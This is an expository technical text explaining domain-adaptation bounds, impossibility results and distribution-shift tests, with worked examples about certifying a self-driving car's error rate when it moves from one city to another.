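The VC dimension is one for thresholds. It is two for intervals, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two gaps but cannot contain the shortest and longest of three gaps without the middle one. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 999 measurements with a threshold has a VC dimension of 1,000. For neural networks, the VC dimension generally rises with the number of adjustable parameters, which is often in the millions.

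*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies the closely related task of checking a log against a known distribution. A number of records proportional to d/ε² is enough to detect any difference larger than ε on the sets in the class. If the class contains every possible set, the distance becomes the total variation distance, and no finite number of records is enough on continuous data.

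### Telling two cities apart with a classifier

Ben-David and colleagues show how to compute the distance between two logs. The operator mixes the records, labels each with the city it came from, and trains a classifier to guess the label. Let e<sub>S</sub> be the share of old-city records that the classifier assigns to the new city, and e<sub>T</sub> the share of new-city records that it assigns to the old one. If the classifier is the best one in the class, then:

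½ d̂ = 1 − (e<sub>S</sub> + e<sub>T</sub>)

If the best classifier can only guess, its error rates on the two areas add up to 100% and the distance is zero. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is 2, the maximum. For the HΔH-divergence, each candidate classifier must sort points by whether two rules in H disagree on them.

In the last section's worked example, gaps were spread evenly between 2 and 12 seconds in the old city and between 0 and 8 seconds in the new one. The best classifier based on an interval labels any gap under 8 seconds "new city". It mislabels 60% of the old city's gaps and none of the new city's, so half the distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, or 40%, as before.

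Now suppose that training stops early, with a classifier that guesses "new city" for gaps under five seconds. It misclassifies 30% of the old city's gaps and 37.5% of the new city's, so half the distance appears to be 32.5%. Any classifier short of the best one makes the distance look too small, which is unsafe for a similarity claim because the two cities seem more alike than they are.

The measured distance can be zero even when the true distance is at its maximum. In the earlier example, wet roads and darkness always go together in the old city and never do in the new one. A classifier that uses only one of these attributes does no better than guessing, so it gives a distance of zero. One that adds the two attributes and applies a threshold can get three of the four combinations right, which puts half the distance at 50%. Only a classifier that can represent "wet or dark but not both"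 gives the true figure of 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues call the exact search for the best classifier computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, and in their experiments they trained classifiers using an easier substitute for the error rate. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that the HΔH-divergence is hard to compute in general.

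Overfitting can make the estimate too high, because a flexible classifier can memorise which record came from which city and appear to separate two identical cities. Scoring the classifier on fresh records removes this error, but the result is only a lower limit on the distance. An upper limit requires proof that no other classifier in the class would separate the cities better, and training a neural network doesn't provide that proof.

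### How many independent scenes the estimate needs

Even with the best classifier, the distance between two logs differs by chance from the distance between the cities. Theorem 2 includes a term for this difference, 4√[(2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′], where m′ is the number of scenes from each city and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With a billion scenes from each city and d = 1,000, log(2m′) is about 21.4 and the term is about 4√(42,800/10⁹), or 0.026, which adds 2.6 percentage points to the bound on target error. With d = 1,000,000, the term is about 0.83, so the bound is almost vacuous even before the other terms are added.

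| Independent scenes from each city | d = 1 | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.3% | 68% | over 100% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 2.6% | 83% |
| 1 trillion | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% |

Accident rates are a few per million, so an operator might want a sampling term of at most one in a million. At d = 1,000 this takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> scenes from each city. A car that met a new independent scene every second would need more than 40 billion years to collect them.

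The formula is somewhat pessimistic. Theorem 2 needs only half the divergence, so its proof would also work with half the sampling term, which would require a quarter of the scenes. The rate that Bun and colleagues give, d/ε², comes to 10<sup>15</sup> scenes if the constant is about one. Better mathematics can't reduce the number much further, because even estimating how often a single common situation occurs, such as one that makes up half of all driving, to within one in a million takes about a trillion independent scenes.

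Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kifer and colleagues and Ben-David and colleagues assume that each record is a separate random draw. A camera that takes ten frames a second during a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 nearly identical frames, which give the operator little more information than one frame would. Frames from the same drive also share the weather, the time of day and the route. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would collect a billion frames in 28 days, but in a month without snow, none of those frames would show a snowy street.

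Survey statisticians treat n records with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. An hour's drive gives 36,000 frames. If their average correlation is only 1%, they are equivalent to about 100 independent frames. If it rains for the whole hour, they give only one observation of whether it rains.

If every mile gave one independent scene, collecting a billion scenes from each city would take a billion miles of driving in each, nearly four times what Waymo had driven in all its cities by June 2026. With the 8.6 million miles it had driven in Atlanta, where it already operates, the sampling term would be 0.25 at d = 1,000, even if the log from the other city were equally long. The new city in a similarity claim would have a shorter log, because the company has done only test drives there.

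Treating each whole drive as one record makes the records more nearly independent, but it leaves far fewer of them and increases the distance between the two cities' distributions. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that, for processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, arbitrarily small differences in the chances of moving between states can produce a total variation distance of 100% between the resulting sequences. Suppose the car ahead brakes in 1% of seconds in one city and in 1.1% in another. A single second gives almost no evidence of which city it comes from, but a long enough drive would identify the city almost every time.

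### How the choice of features changes the distance

The distance between two cities also depends on which features each record contains. In the earlier example, the right threshold for a left turn is five seconds in one city and six in the other, and λ is 8%. If gap lengths have the same distribution in both cities, the distance computed from a log of gap lengths alone is zero. The bound for the five-second rule is then 0 + 0 + 8%, which equals its target error, but the whole 8% comes from λ, which the operator cannot see.

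Now suppose the log also includes the speed of the oncoming car, which is always 50 km/h in the old city and 70 km/h in the new one. If H contains rules that use both measurements, one of those rules is right in both cities, so λ is zero. But speed separates the two cities perfectly, so half the distance is 100% and the bound is vacuous. The cities are the same as before, but adding speed to the log has moved the whole difference between them from the unobservable λ to the observable distance.

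Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove the general result that applying a fixed transformation to the records, such as dropping a feature, cannot increase the HΔH-divergence or reduce λ. Rules that use only the transformed records are a subset of the original rules, which may leave fewer disagreements to compare and may exclude the best joint rule.

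Their two-feature example is built like the one with wet and dark roads. Keeping either feature gives zero distance and zero source error, but the target error is zero for one feature and 100% for the other. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to tell which feature to keep.

A common way to train a system for a new domain is to look for features on which the old and new domains look alike. Johansson and colleagues show that the training objective can reach its minimum while error in the new domain is as high as possible. A small distance measured on such features is weak evidence that the domains are similar, because training selects features partly to make that distance small.

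Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. If the log includes map coordinates, any two cities are 100% apart. Camera images probably put them nearly as far apart, because vegetation, buildings and road signs identify a city without necessarily making it harder to drive in. The operator can leave some things out, but Theorem 2 applies to a car only if H contains the car's own rule, so the log has to include everything the car's software reacts to.

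### Algorithms that accept a new area or reject it

The difficulty of computing these distances led Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, to drop the distance and ask for a decision. Their algorithm receives labelled records from the source and unlabelled records from the target. It either rejects the target or accepts it and supplies a classifier, and it must meet two conditions with high probability:

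- **Soundness.** If the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε, provided that some rule in the class is always right in both domains. If no such rule exists, the limit is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the algorithm accepts.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the target's input distribution, which makes it attractive for a city that the operator hardly knows. But completeness is a weak requirement, since an algorithm can meet it and still reject every city that differs at all from the old one. A rejection is also not evidence that the system would do badly in the new city.

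One method compares the *moments* of the two logs, which are the averages of the measurements and of their products up to some fixed number of factors. It rejects if any moment differs too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the decision. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, any two polynomials of low enough degree are therefore about as far apart in the new city as in the old one. The method works for classes in which each rule lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together.

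The other method finds the *disagreement region*, the set of inputs for which the source data do not determine the right answer. In the worked example, the right threshold is six seconds in both cities. Suppose the old city's labelled records show only that it lies between 5.99 and 6.01 seconds. If one threshold is right in both cities, the answer is uncertain for only 0.25% of the new city's gaps. A car that accepts gaps of five seconds or more can then be wrong for at most 12.6% of gaps in the new city. Its true error there is 12.5%, whereas Theorem 2 gave a limit of 50%.

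The improvement comes from using the old city's labels to rule out absurd thresholds, so the comparison no longer has to allow for a rule that goes at any gap. When the labels can't rule these thresholds out, the method correctly rejects. This happens in the earlier example of an old city with only long gaps and a new one with only short gaps, where all of the new city's gaps lie inside the disagreement region.

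Klivans and colleagues prove how long such algorithms take for several classes of rules. In the table, n is the number of measurements in each record, and a *halfspace* is a rule that compares a weighted sum of those measurements with a threshold.

| Class of rules | Distribution of source inputs | λ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a threshold of zero | log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve) | any | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
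| All halfspaces | bell curve | zero | n<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup> |
| All halfspaces | bell curve, or random yes-or-no answers | any | about n<sup>O(1/ε²)</sup> |
| Decision trees of size s | random yes-or-no answers | any | n<sup>O(log(s/ε))</sup> |
| Convex sets | bell curve | zero | at least 2<sup>Ω(n)</sup> |

With 100 measurements and an ε of 1%, ignoring constants, n<sup>log(1/ε)</sup> is about a billion steps and n<sup>1/ε²</sup> is 10<sup>20,000</sup>. Convex sets are hard here, although they take much less time in ordinary learning, where the source and target are the same. None of these classes resembles the software that drives a car, and no city's traffic follows a bell curve in every measurement.

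Chandrasekaran and colleagues bring the idea closer to what a safety assessor needs. They compare one trained classifier only with rules in a chosen neighbourhood around it, whereas the fixed-rule distance in the last section allowed any rule in H. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to contain the right rule and narrow enough for the search to be feasible. Training and testing are separate steps, so one party could train the classifier and another could run the test on unlabelled records from the new area. Some of their tests must also accept a wide class of harmless changes in the inputs, which the basic completeness condition does not require.

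All these running times depend on knowing something about the source distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such knowledge the task is as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces. It also proves that rejecting a whole target is computationally equivalent to abstaining on individual inputs. For a car, abstaining would mean refusing scenes in the new city that look unlike the old city. The definition limits how often the system may abstain in the source but not in the target, so the car could refuse most of the new city.

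The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for halfspaces if the learner can get the right answers for inputs it chooses before it has access to the target. The nearest equivalent in driving would be having experts judge constructed scenes, but nobody has shown that this would help with rules as complicated as a driving system's.

### Shift multiaccuracy

When no rule is perfect, the best earlier guarantee for these algorithms was a target error of at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the source error of the best rule for the source. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed opt. The new quantity is the *shift multiaccuracy error* of a classifier h:

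SMAE(h) = sup<sub>f∈H</sub> ( Pr<sub>T</sub>[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr<sub>S</sub>[f(x) ≠ y] )

Here y is the right answer recorded in the source. For each rival rule f, the formula takes the rate at which h and f disagree in the target and subtracts f's source error. A rival that does badly in the old city therefore counts for less. The operator can estimate every part of the formula from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

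The proof starts like that of Theorem 2. The target error of h is at most the target error of h∗, the best joint rule, plus the rate at which h and h∗ disagree in the target. By the definition of SMAE, that rate is at most the source error of h∗ plus SMAE(h). The two errors of h∗ add up to λ, so:

ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h)

The car goes at gaps of five seconds or more, but the right threshold is six. If H contains all thresholds, SMAE is determined by the rule that goes at any gap. That rule disagrees with the car on 62.5% of the new city's gaps and is wrong on 40% of the old city's, and SMAE is the difference, 22.5%. Since λ is zero, target error is at most 22.5%, compared with 42.5% under the fixed-rule bound in the last section.

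The triangle inequality shows that this bound is never worse than the fixed-rule bound and is better by at most twice the source error, which is how often the car is wrong in the old city. A car that is almost never wrong there therefore gains almost nothing. The accept-or-reject algorithms remove opt from λ + opt, which can at most halve the sum, because λ includes the source error of one rule in H and so is at least as large as opt. If the two cities are identical and the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, λ is 4% and the guarantee falls from 6% to 4%, plus ε. To achieve this, the algorithm may have to choose between answers at random, which would be unusual in a car.

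Stavropoulos also proves that, for halfspaces and bell-curve inputs, any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs at least n<sup>Ω(1/ε)</sup> time to achieve this stronger guarantee. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is one such algorithm. With 100 measurements and an ε of 1%, the bound is about 10<sup>200</sup> steps, again ignoring constants.

λ remains in the guarantee. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error proportional to λ in the worst case, and the completeness condition shows why. In the two cities with identical gap lengths but different right thresholds, the inputs have the same distribution, so the algorithm must accept the new city. The five-second rule has a source error of zero and an SMAE of zero, and it is wrong for 8% of the gaps in the new city.

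## Whether one way of driving is right in both areas

Theorem 2 and the accept-or-reject algorithms are useful only if λ is small, meaning that some rule in H makes few errors in both cities. The operator can't tell from unlabelled logs whether λ is small. A better method might not depend on λ, but without one the operator needs some other reason to believe that λ is small.

### Which assumptions are enough

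*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three conditions: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for adaptation to succeed, even with the simplest method, which picks the rule in H with the fewest errors on the old data. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two conditions.

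A *learner* in this paper is any procedure that takes m labelled inputs from the source and n unlabelled inputs from the target and returns a rule, which need not belong to H. The learner succeeds if the rule's target error is, with high probability, at most ε above that of the best rule in H. The paper gives two results:

- **Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough.** This holds if, on some set of inputs, the rules in H pick out more than two different sets, each nested inside the next, as thresholds do. For any ε, however small, there are a source domain and a target distribution of inputs that defeat every learner at every sample size. For each learner, some choice of right answers satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, yet gives a target error of at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.
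- **Covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence are not enough.** This holds if the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The conclusion is the same, except that the divergence is at most ε and λ may be large.

In both results, the inputs of the two cities are fixed before the learner is chosen, so even a method designed for those two cities, with unlimited logs from both, would still fail. Only target labels can help, and the theorems don't apply to learners that have them.

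These worst-case results imply that a guarantee has to rest on more than covariate shift and similar inputs, though they don't show that any two real cities are like this.

### An example with twelve gap lengths

Example 6 in the paper places the inputs of two domains alternately along a line, a distance ξ apart. With ξ = 2/23, each domain has six points. If we rescale the line to put neighbouring points one second apart, they can stand for gaps in traffic. Gaps in the old city last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 seconds, each equally often, and gaps in the new city last 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. The right output is 0 ("go") for every gap in the old city and 1 ("wait") for every gap in the new one. H contains the rules "wait if the gap is shorter than t seconds".

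Covariate shift holds, because no gap length occurs in both cities and so none has two right answers. The car uses the rule that always outputs 0, and the terms of Theorem 2 are:

- **Source error.** Going is always right in the old city, so this is 0.
- **Half the HΔH-divergence.** As with the rounded gaps earlier, any interval contains at most one more gap length from one city than from the other, so half the divergence is 1/6.
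- **λ.** A rule that waits only at the zero-second gap is always right in the old city and wrong for five of the new city's six gaps. Raising the threshold by two seconds corrects one error in the new city and adds one in the old city, so the sum never falls below 5/6.

The bound is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals the car's true target error, since it goes every time it should wait. (The paper gives the distance as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, which leaves out constant factors.) An operator who set λ to zero because of covariate shift would get a bound of 17%, although the car's true target error is 100%.

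Covariate shift allows the right answer to alternate from one second to the next, implausible as that may seem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. No two camera images of a street are identical, so for raw driving scenes the assumption excludes almost nothing. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a related result about learned features. If a set of features helps in one target domain, it does worse than a constant guess in infinitely many others. An operator really relies on a separate assumption, that similar scenes have similar right answers.

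Re-weighting the old data, so that each old situation counts in proportion to how common it is in the new city, doesn't remove the problem. In another pair of examples from the paper, with ε set to 5%, the old city's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right output is 1 up to 0.85, 0 from there to 0.95, and 1 again above that. The new city has only inputs above 0.95. The best rule for the old city outputs 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, so it is wrong for only 5% of the old inputs.

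If the right output above 0.95 is still 1 in the new city, the original rule is always wrong there and a rule fitted to the re-weighted data is always right. If the right output has changed to 0, the reverse is true. The operator has the same data in both cases, and λ is small in both (10% and 5%, respectively).

### Two cities that look the same from the logs

The proofs of both theorems compare two possible versions of the new city. In the twelve-gap example, waiting is always right in one version and going is always right in the other. Both versions have the same inputs and the same labelled data from the old city, so a learner cannot distinguish them. Any rule it returns is wrong about each gap in exactly one version, so its error rates in the two versions add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

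The same argument works for less extreme differences. If the right answers in the two versions differ for a share p of the new city's scenes, any rule's error rates in the two versions add up to at least p, so at least one of them must be p/2 or more.

An operator making a safety claim already has a driving rule and wants to certify it. Suppose the new city has two possible versions that produce unlabelled logs with the same distribution, and the car is always right in the first but wrong 8% of the time in the second. A method that uses only these logs to decide whether to certify an error rate below 1% will certify both versions equally often. If it wrongly certifies the second version at most 5% of the time, it also certifies the first at most 5% of the time, however many unlabelled logs the operator collects.

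*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that, if the classifier can be any function, its accuracy in the target can be determined if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave one possibility for the target's right answers. The paper concludes that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

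A system could also hedge by returning several possible answers. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study *prediction sets*, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability for each class of scene. They construct two target domains with the same unlabelled data and prove that a method without target labels can meet that probability in both only by returning longer lists than necessary in one of them. A car whose list is "go or wait" would presumably wait, so hedging would lead to needless waiting.

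Hedging works only if some action is acceptable in both areas. In the invented City C, where drivers often run the first second of a red light, hesitating on green is the safe choice, but it might cause a rear-end collision in a city where the drivers behind expect a prompt start.

### Local traffic rules

The correct way to drive through the same scene can depend on local traffic law. All 50 American states allow a right turn at a red light after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, according to SlashGear's *Turning Right On Red Can Get You A Ticket*. New York City prohibits right turns on red unless a sign permits them, according to the legal website FindLaw. Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City Streets Allow Right on Red* (2019) describes the exceptions, along with nine places where drivers may turn left on red. SlashGear adds that drivers in Europe do not turn on red.

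Corners with a sign do not raise λ, because "obey the sign" is right everywhere. The conflict comes when no sign is in view. A car that has stopped at a red light and is waiting to turn right, with a long enough gap in traffic, may then go in most American cities but must wait in New York.

An operator can learn the written traffic rules from the traffic code instead of inferring them from driving logs. In the theory's terms, reading a rule labels every scene it covers. The impossibility theorems assume that no such information about right answers in the target area is available, so they are less of a threat for written rules than for unwritten ones, such as how long a driver waits before pushing into a queue, or whether oncoming drivers will let a left-turning car through.

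For unwritten rules, an operator could watch what local drivers do. These observations are also labels, but unreliable ones. One New York driver told Bay News 9 that he always got stuck at a corner where turning on red was legal, and another complained about drivers who sit there. A log of that corner would include many cases of drivers waiting when they could go.

### Recording the city moves the problem but does not remove it

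Suppose, with invented numbers, that red lights with no sign and a clear gap for a right turn make up 2% of situations in the old city and 3% in the new one. The car should go in the old city but wait in the new one. The cities are otherwise the same, and the car's rules are perfect in every other situation.

If the inputs do not show which city the car is in, any rule treats these scenes the same way in both. A rule that goes is wrong for 3% of situations in the new city, and a rule that waits is wrong for 2% in the old one. λ is therefore 2%. More generally, each kind of scene whose right answer differs must cause an error in one city or the other, so λ is at least the sum of the smaller of its two probabilities over all such scenes:

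λ ≥ Σ<sub>x: f<sub>S</sub>(x) ≠ f<sub>T</sub>(x)</sub> min{p<sub>S</sub>(x), p<sub>T</sub>(x)}

Here p<sub>S</sub>(x) and p<sub>T</sub>(x) are the probabilities of scene x in the old and new cities. This sum is the *shared probability* of the scenes in dispute, and no choice of H can reduce it.

Now suppose the inputs do include the city, for example through map coordinates. A single rule can then have the car go on red in one city and wait in the other, so λ falls to zero. But if rules can use the coordinates freely, the two cities are 100% apart, as in the last section, and the bound is vacuous.

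The operator could restrict H so that a rule may depend on which city the car is in only when deciding whether to turn on red. H would then contain four rules: always turn, never turn, turn only in the old city, and turn only in the new city. "Always turn" and "turn only in the old city" disagree on 3% of situations in the new city and on none in the old city, so half the divergence is 3%.

| What the rules can use | Half the divergence | λ | Sum |
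|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the city | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| The city, only when turning on red | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| The city, in every decision | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Half the divergence plus λ is at least 3% if H contains a rule that drives everywhere by the old city's customs. That rule has a source error of zero and a target error of 3%, and by Theorem 2 no rule in H can have a target error greater than its source error plus this sum. The choice of features affects only how the 3% is divided between the two terms. If the car's software follows New York's law, its real error could be zero, but the limit would still be at least 3%.

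The operator can get below 3% by removing from H the rules that break the new city's law, and it can justify this by reading the law. If the only rule left is "turn only in the old city", the divergence and λ are both zero. But if the law has changed, or the operator has misread it, the limit will be wrong and the operator won't be able to tell from the logs.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what goes wrong when a system discards the information that separates two domains. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right output is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right output is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. The rule "output 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise" is right in both domains, so λ is zero if H contains it.

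The system then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Inputs in both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between the domains is zero. But the correct output is 1 for inputs above ½ in the source and for inputs below ½ in the target, and 0 otherwise. Any rule is therefore wrong in exactly one domain for each input, which raises λ from 0 to 1. A rule that is perfect in the source is now always wrong in the target. The sign of the original input had shown which city it came from, and the transformation removed that information.

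Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the two errors combined for any system that makes decisions from a shared set of features. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* d<sub>JS</sub>, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the right answers differ between the domains by at least as much as the features do, then:

ε<sub>S</sub> + ε<sub>T</sub> ≥ ½ (d<sub>JS</sub>(right answers) − d<sub>JS</sub>(features))²

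Suppose "go" is the right answer in 60% of the old city's scenes and 30% of the new city's, and the features have the same distribution in both. The formula gives a combined error of at least 3.3%, but a simpler argument gives at least 30%. Any rule based on these features must choose "go" equally often in both cities, so its "go" rates differ from the correct ones by at least 30 percentage points in total, and its two error rates must add up to at least that much. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not give the tightest possible limit. In their example it gives zero, although the errors add up to 100%.

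If learned features make two cities look alike, but the car has to yield much more often in one of them, the features are missing something that affects when the car should yield.

### Counting crashes instead of errors

An operator might try to avoid λ by dropping the idea of right behaviour and recording only whether a finished car crashes in each situation. There would then be no ideal rule that could differ between two cities.

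Let c(x) be the chance that the car crashes in a situation with recorded features x. The crash rate R is the average of c(x) over the city's situations, and the difference between the two cities' rates splits into two parts:

R<sub>T</sub> − R<sub>S</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> (p<sub>T</sub>(x) − p<sub>S</sub>(x)) c<sub>S</sub>(x) + Σ<sub>x</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(x) (c<sub>T</sub>(x) − c<sub>S</sub>(x))

The first sum comes from situations occurring with different frequencies in the two areas, and it is never larger than the total variation distance. The second comes from differences between the areas in the chance of a crash in the same recorded situation. If the record includes everything that affects the chance of a crash, the second sum is zero, and the limit is the old crash rate plus that distance, without λ.

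But no record is that complete. Records omit other drivers' intentions, for example. City A and City C, from the first section, have the same recorded situations with the same frequencies, so the distance between them is zero. The whole difference between their crash rates (1.45 and 3.35 per million situations) is in the second sum.

The operator could add the missing cause to the record. Suppose that in dry conditions the car meets a driver about to run a red light in 0.1% of situations in City A and 0.3% in City C, and that one in a thousand of these meetings ends in a crash. If there are no other crashes in dry conditions, this gives the original rates of one and three per million. Each situation in the record now has the same chance of a crash in both cities, so the second sum is zero. The distance rises from zero to 0.19%, because dry situations are 95% of the total. The limit on City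 C's rate is then about 1,900 per million, which is valid but more than 500 times the actual rate. To compute it, the operator would also need to know how often drivers are about to run a red light, which it could only estimate from signs the car's sensors detect, such as an approaching car's speed.

The operator can't reliably estimate the total variation distance from logs, as the last section explained, and would instead need a distance over a limited class of sets. Unless that class includes the sets of situations in which crashes are likely, the limit needs an additional term for the mismatch, which plays much the same role as λ. Counting crashes therefore replaces the assumption that one way of driving is right in both cities with the assumption that the recorded features explain crashes equally well in both.

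### Bounds that replace λ

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound without λ. For yes-or-no rules, it is Theorem 1 with half the HΔH-divergence in place of the L1 distance:

ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + min{ E<sub>D<sub>S</sub></sub>|f<sub>S</sub> − f<sub>T</sub>|, E<sub>D<sub>T</sub></sub>|f<sub>S</sub> − f<sub>T</sub>| }

Under covariate shift the last term is zero, so similar inputs and a low source error would be enough to guarantee a low target error. That contradicts the impossibility theorems. In the twelve-gap example, the formula gives an upper bound of 0 + 1/6 + 0, or 17%, on the target error, but the car is wrong every time. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for any H, but the supporting lemma compares only pairs of rules in H. The bound holds if H contains the labelling functions of both cities.

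With that condition, however, λ is never larger than the term that replaces it, so Theorem 2 gives a limit at least as low. In Zhao and colleagues' untransformed example, which uses rules that output 0 on a single interval and 1 elsewhere, λ is ½, the same as their term, and not 1 as they state. This is because the rule that outputs 0 only between −1 and −½ is always right in the source and wrong for half of the target.

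Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take a different approach. The *disagreement discrepancy* between two rules is the rate at which they disagree in the target minus the rate at which they disagree in the source:

Δ(h, h′) = ε<sub>T</sub>(h, h′) − ε<sub>S</sub>(h, h′)

If h′ is the true labelling function y∗, the target error of h is exactly its source error plus Δ(h, y∗). The operator doesn't know y∗, so it trains a *critic*, a rule in H that agrees with the car as much as possible in the old city and disagrees as much as possible in the new one. The assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth. If so, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

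ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε̂<sub>S</sub>(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[ (n<sub>S</sub> + 4n<sub>T</sub>) log(1/δ) / (2n<sub>S</sub>n<sub>T</sub>) ]

Here n<sub>S</sub> and n<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of records from the two cities, and the hats mark values measured on those records. The best possible critic's discrepancy equals the fixed-rule distance of Zhang and colleagues, so this is the fixed-rule bound without λ. The sampling term is also much smaller. With a million independent scenes from each city and 95% confidence, it is 0.27%, compared with 68% in Theorem 2 for a VC dimension of 1,000. This requires scoring the critic on records it did not train on.

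The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make this particular car look bad, whereas the true labelling function wasn't chosen for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, a low target error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling function. The bound held in nearly all of their experiments.

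But Rosenfeld and Garg also point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. An operator who makes the assumption has therefore assumed the conclusion, and the only support for the assumption is past experience with other shifts. The assumption fails in the twelve-gap example, where the best critic's discrepancy is 1/6 and the truth's is 1. It also fails for the two cities with the same gap lengths but different correct thresholds, where every critic that uses only gap length has a discrepancy of zero.

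Adding the city to the inputs brings back the earlier dilemma. A critic that can use it freely will agree with the car throughout the old city and disagree throughout the new one, giving an error limit of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict their critics to linear functions of the features, or of the outputs, of a network tuned only on source data. Such extreme critics are then harder to find, but it is also less certain that any critic's disagreement with the car rises between the cities by at least as much as the car's true error does.

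Finding the best critic is intractable, so the method trains one with a *surrogate*, a substitute objective that is easier to optimise. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains why the choice of surrogate matters. If the surrogate is consistent, then with enough data the best critic for it is also the best for the true discrepancy. Otherwise, the critic may fall short however much data the operator collects, which would make the limit too low, just as a weak classifier makes the distance look too small.

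Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, aim to measure concept shift directly. They point out that the average of |f<sub>S</sub> − f<sub>T</sub>| has no definite value if some scenes occur in only one of the cities, because the right answer to a scene that never occurs is arbitrary. Their solution is *optimal transport*, which pairs old scenes with new ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, apart from a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique. Concept shift is then the average difference between the outcomes of paired scenes. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, develop the same bound further:

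ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + L<sub>h</sub>L′<sub>ℓ</sub> S<sub>Cov</sub> + L<sub>ℓ</sub> S<sub>Cpt</sub>

S<sub>Cov</sub> is the transport distance between the inputs, and S<sub>Cpt</sub> is the concept shift. The L terms are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. They apply here to the rule and to the loss, which can change with the right answer (L<sub>ℓ</sub>) or with the rule's output (L′<sub>ℓ</sub>). A rule that switches abruptly from "wait" to "go" has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound suits smoother outputs, such as a choice of speed.

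The always-0 rule in the twelve-gap example never changes its output, so its L<sub>h</sub> is zero. Every old gap has a different right answer from its new partner, so S<sub>Cpt</sub> is 1 and the limit is 100%, which is correct. But this calculation used the right answers in the new city. The estimators in both papers also need labelled data from the target, because they compare the recorded outcome of each old scene with that of its new partner. The 2025 paper describes its method as "enabling accurate pre-deployment error prediction", but an operator could use it that way only after collecting outcomes in the new city.

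| Bound | What it requires | Limit in the twelve-gap example (true error 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | a value for λ | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | H contains both cities' labelling functions | 17% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | a critic at least as bad as the truth | 17% |
| Chen and Xia | labelled data from the target | 100% |

Both 17% bounds are wrong because the example violates their conditions, and the operator couldn't have detected the violation from its data.

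For crashes, Chen and Xia's estimator also overstates the shift. Suppose two cities are identical, the car crashes in one situation per million in each, and nothing in the records predicts which ones. The true concept shift is zero. But about two in a million pairs will contain exactly one crash, so the estimate is two per million and the limit is three per million, three times the real rate. The 2026 paper proves that this bias disappears when the inputs fully determine the outcome, which isn't true of crashes. An operator with enough crash records from the new city to use this method could also just count the crashes. The method is more useful afterwards, for finding out whether a higher rate came from different situations or from different outcomes in the same situations.

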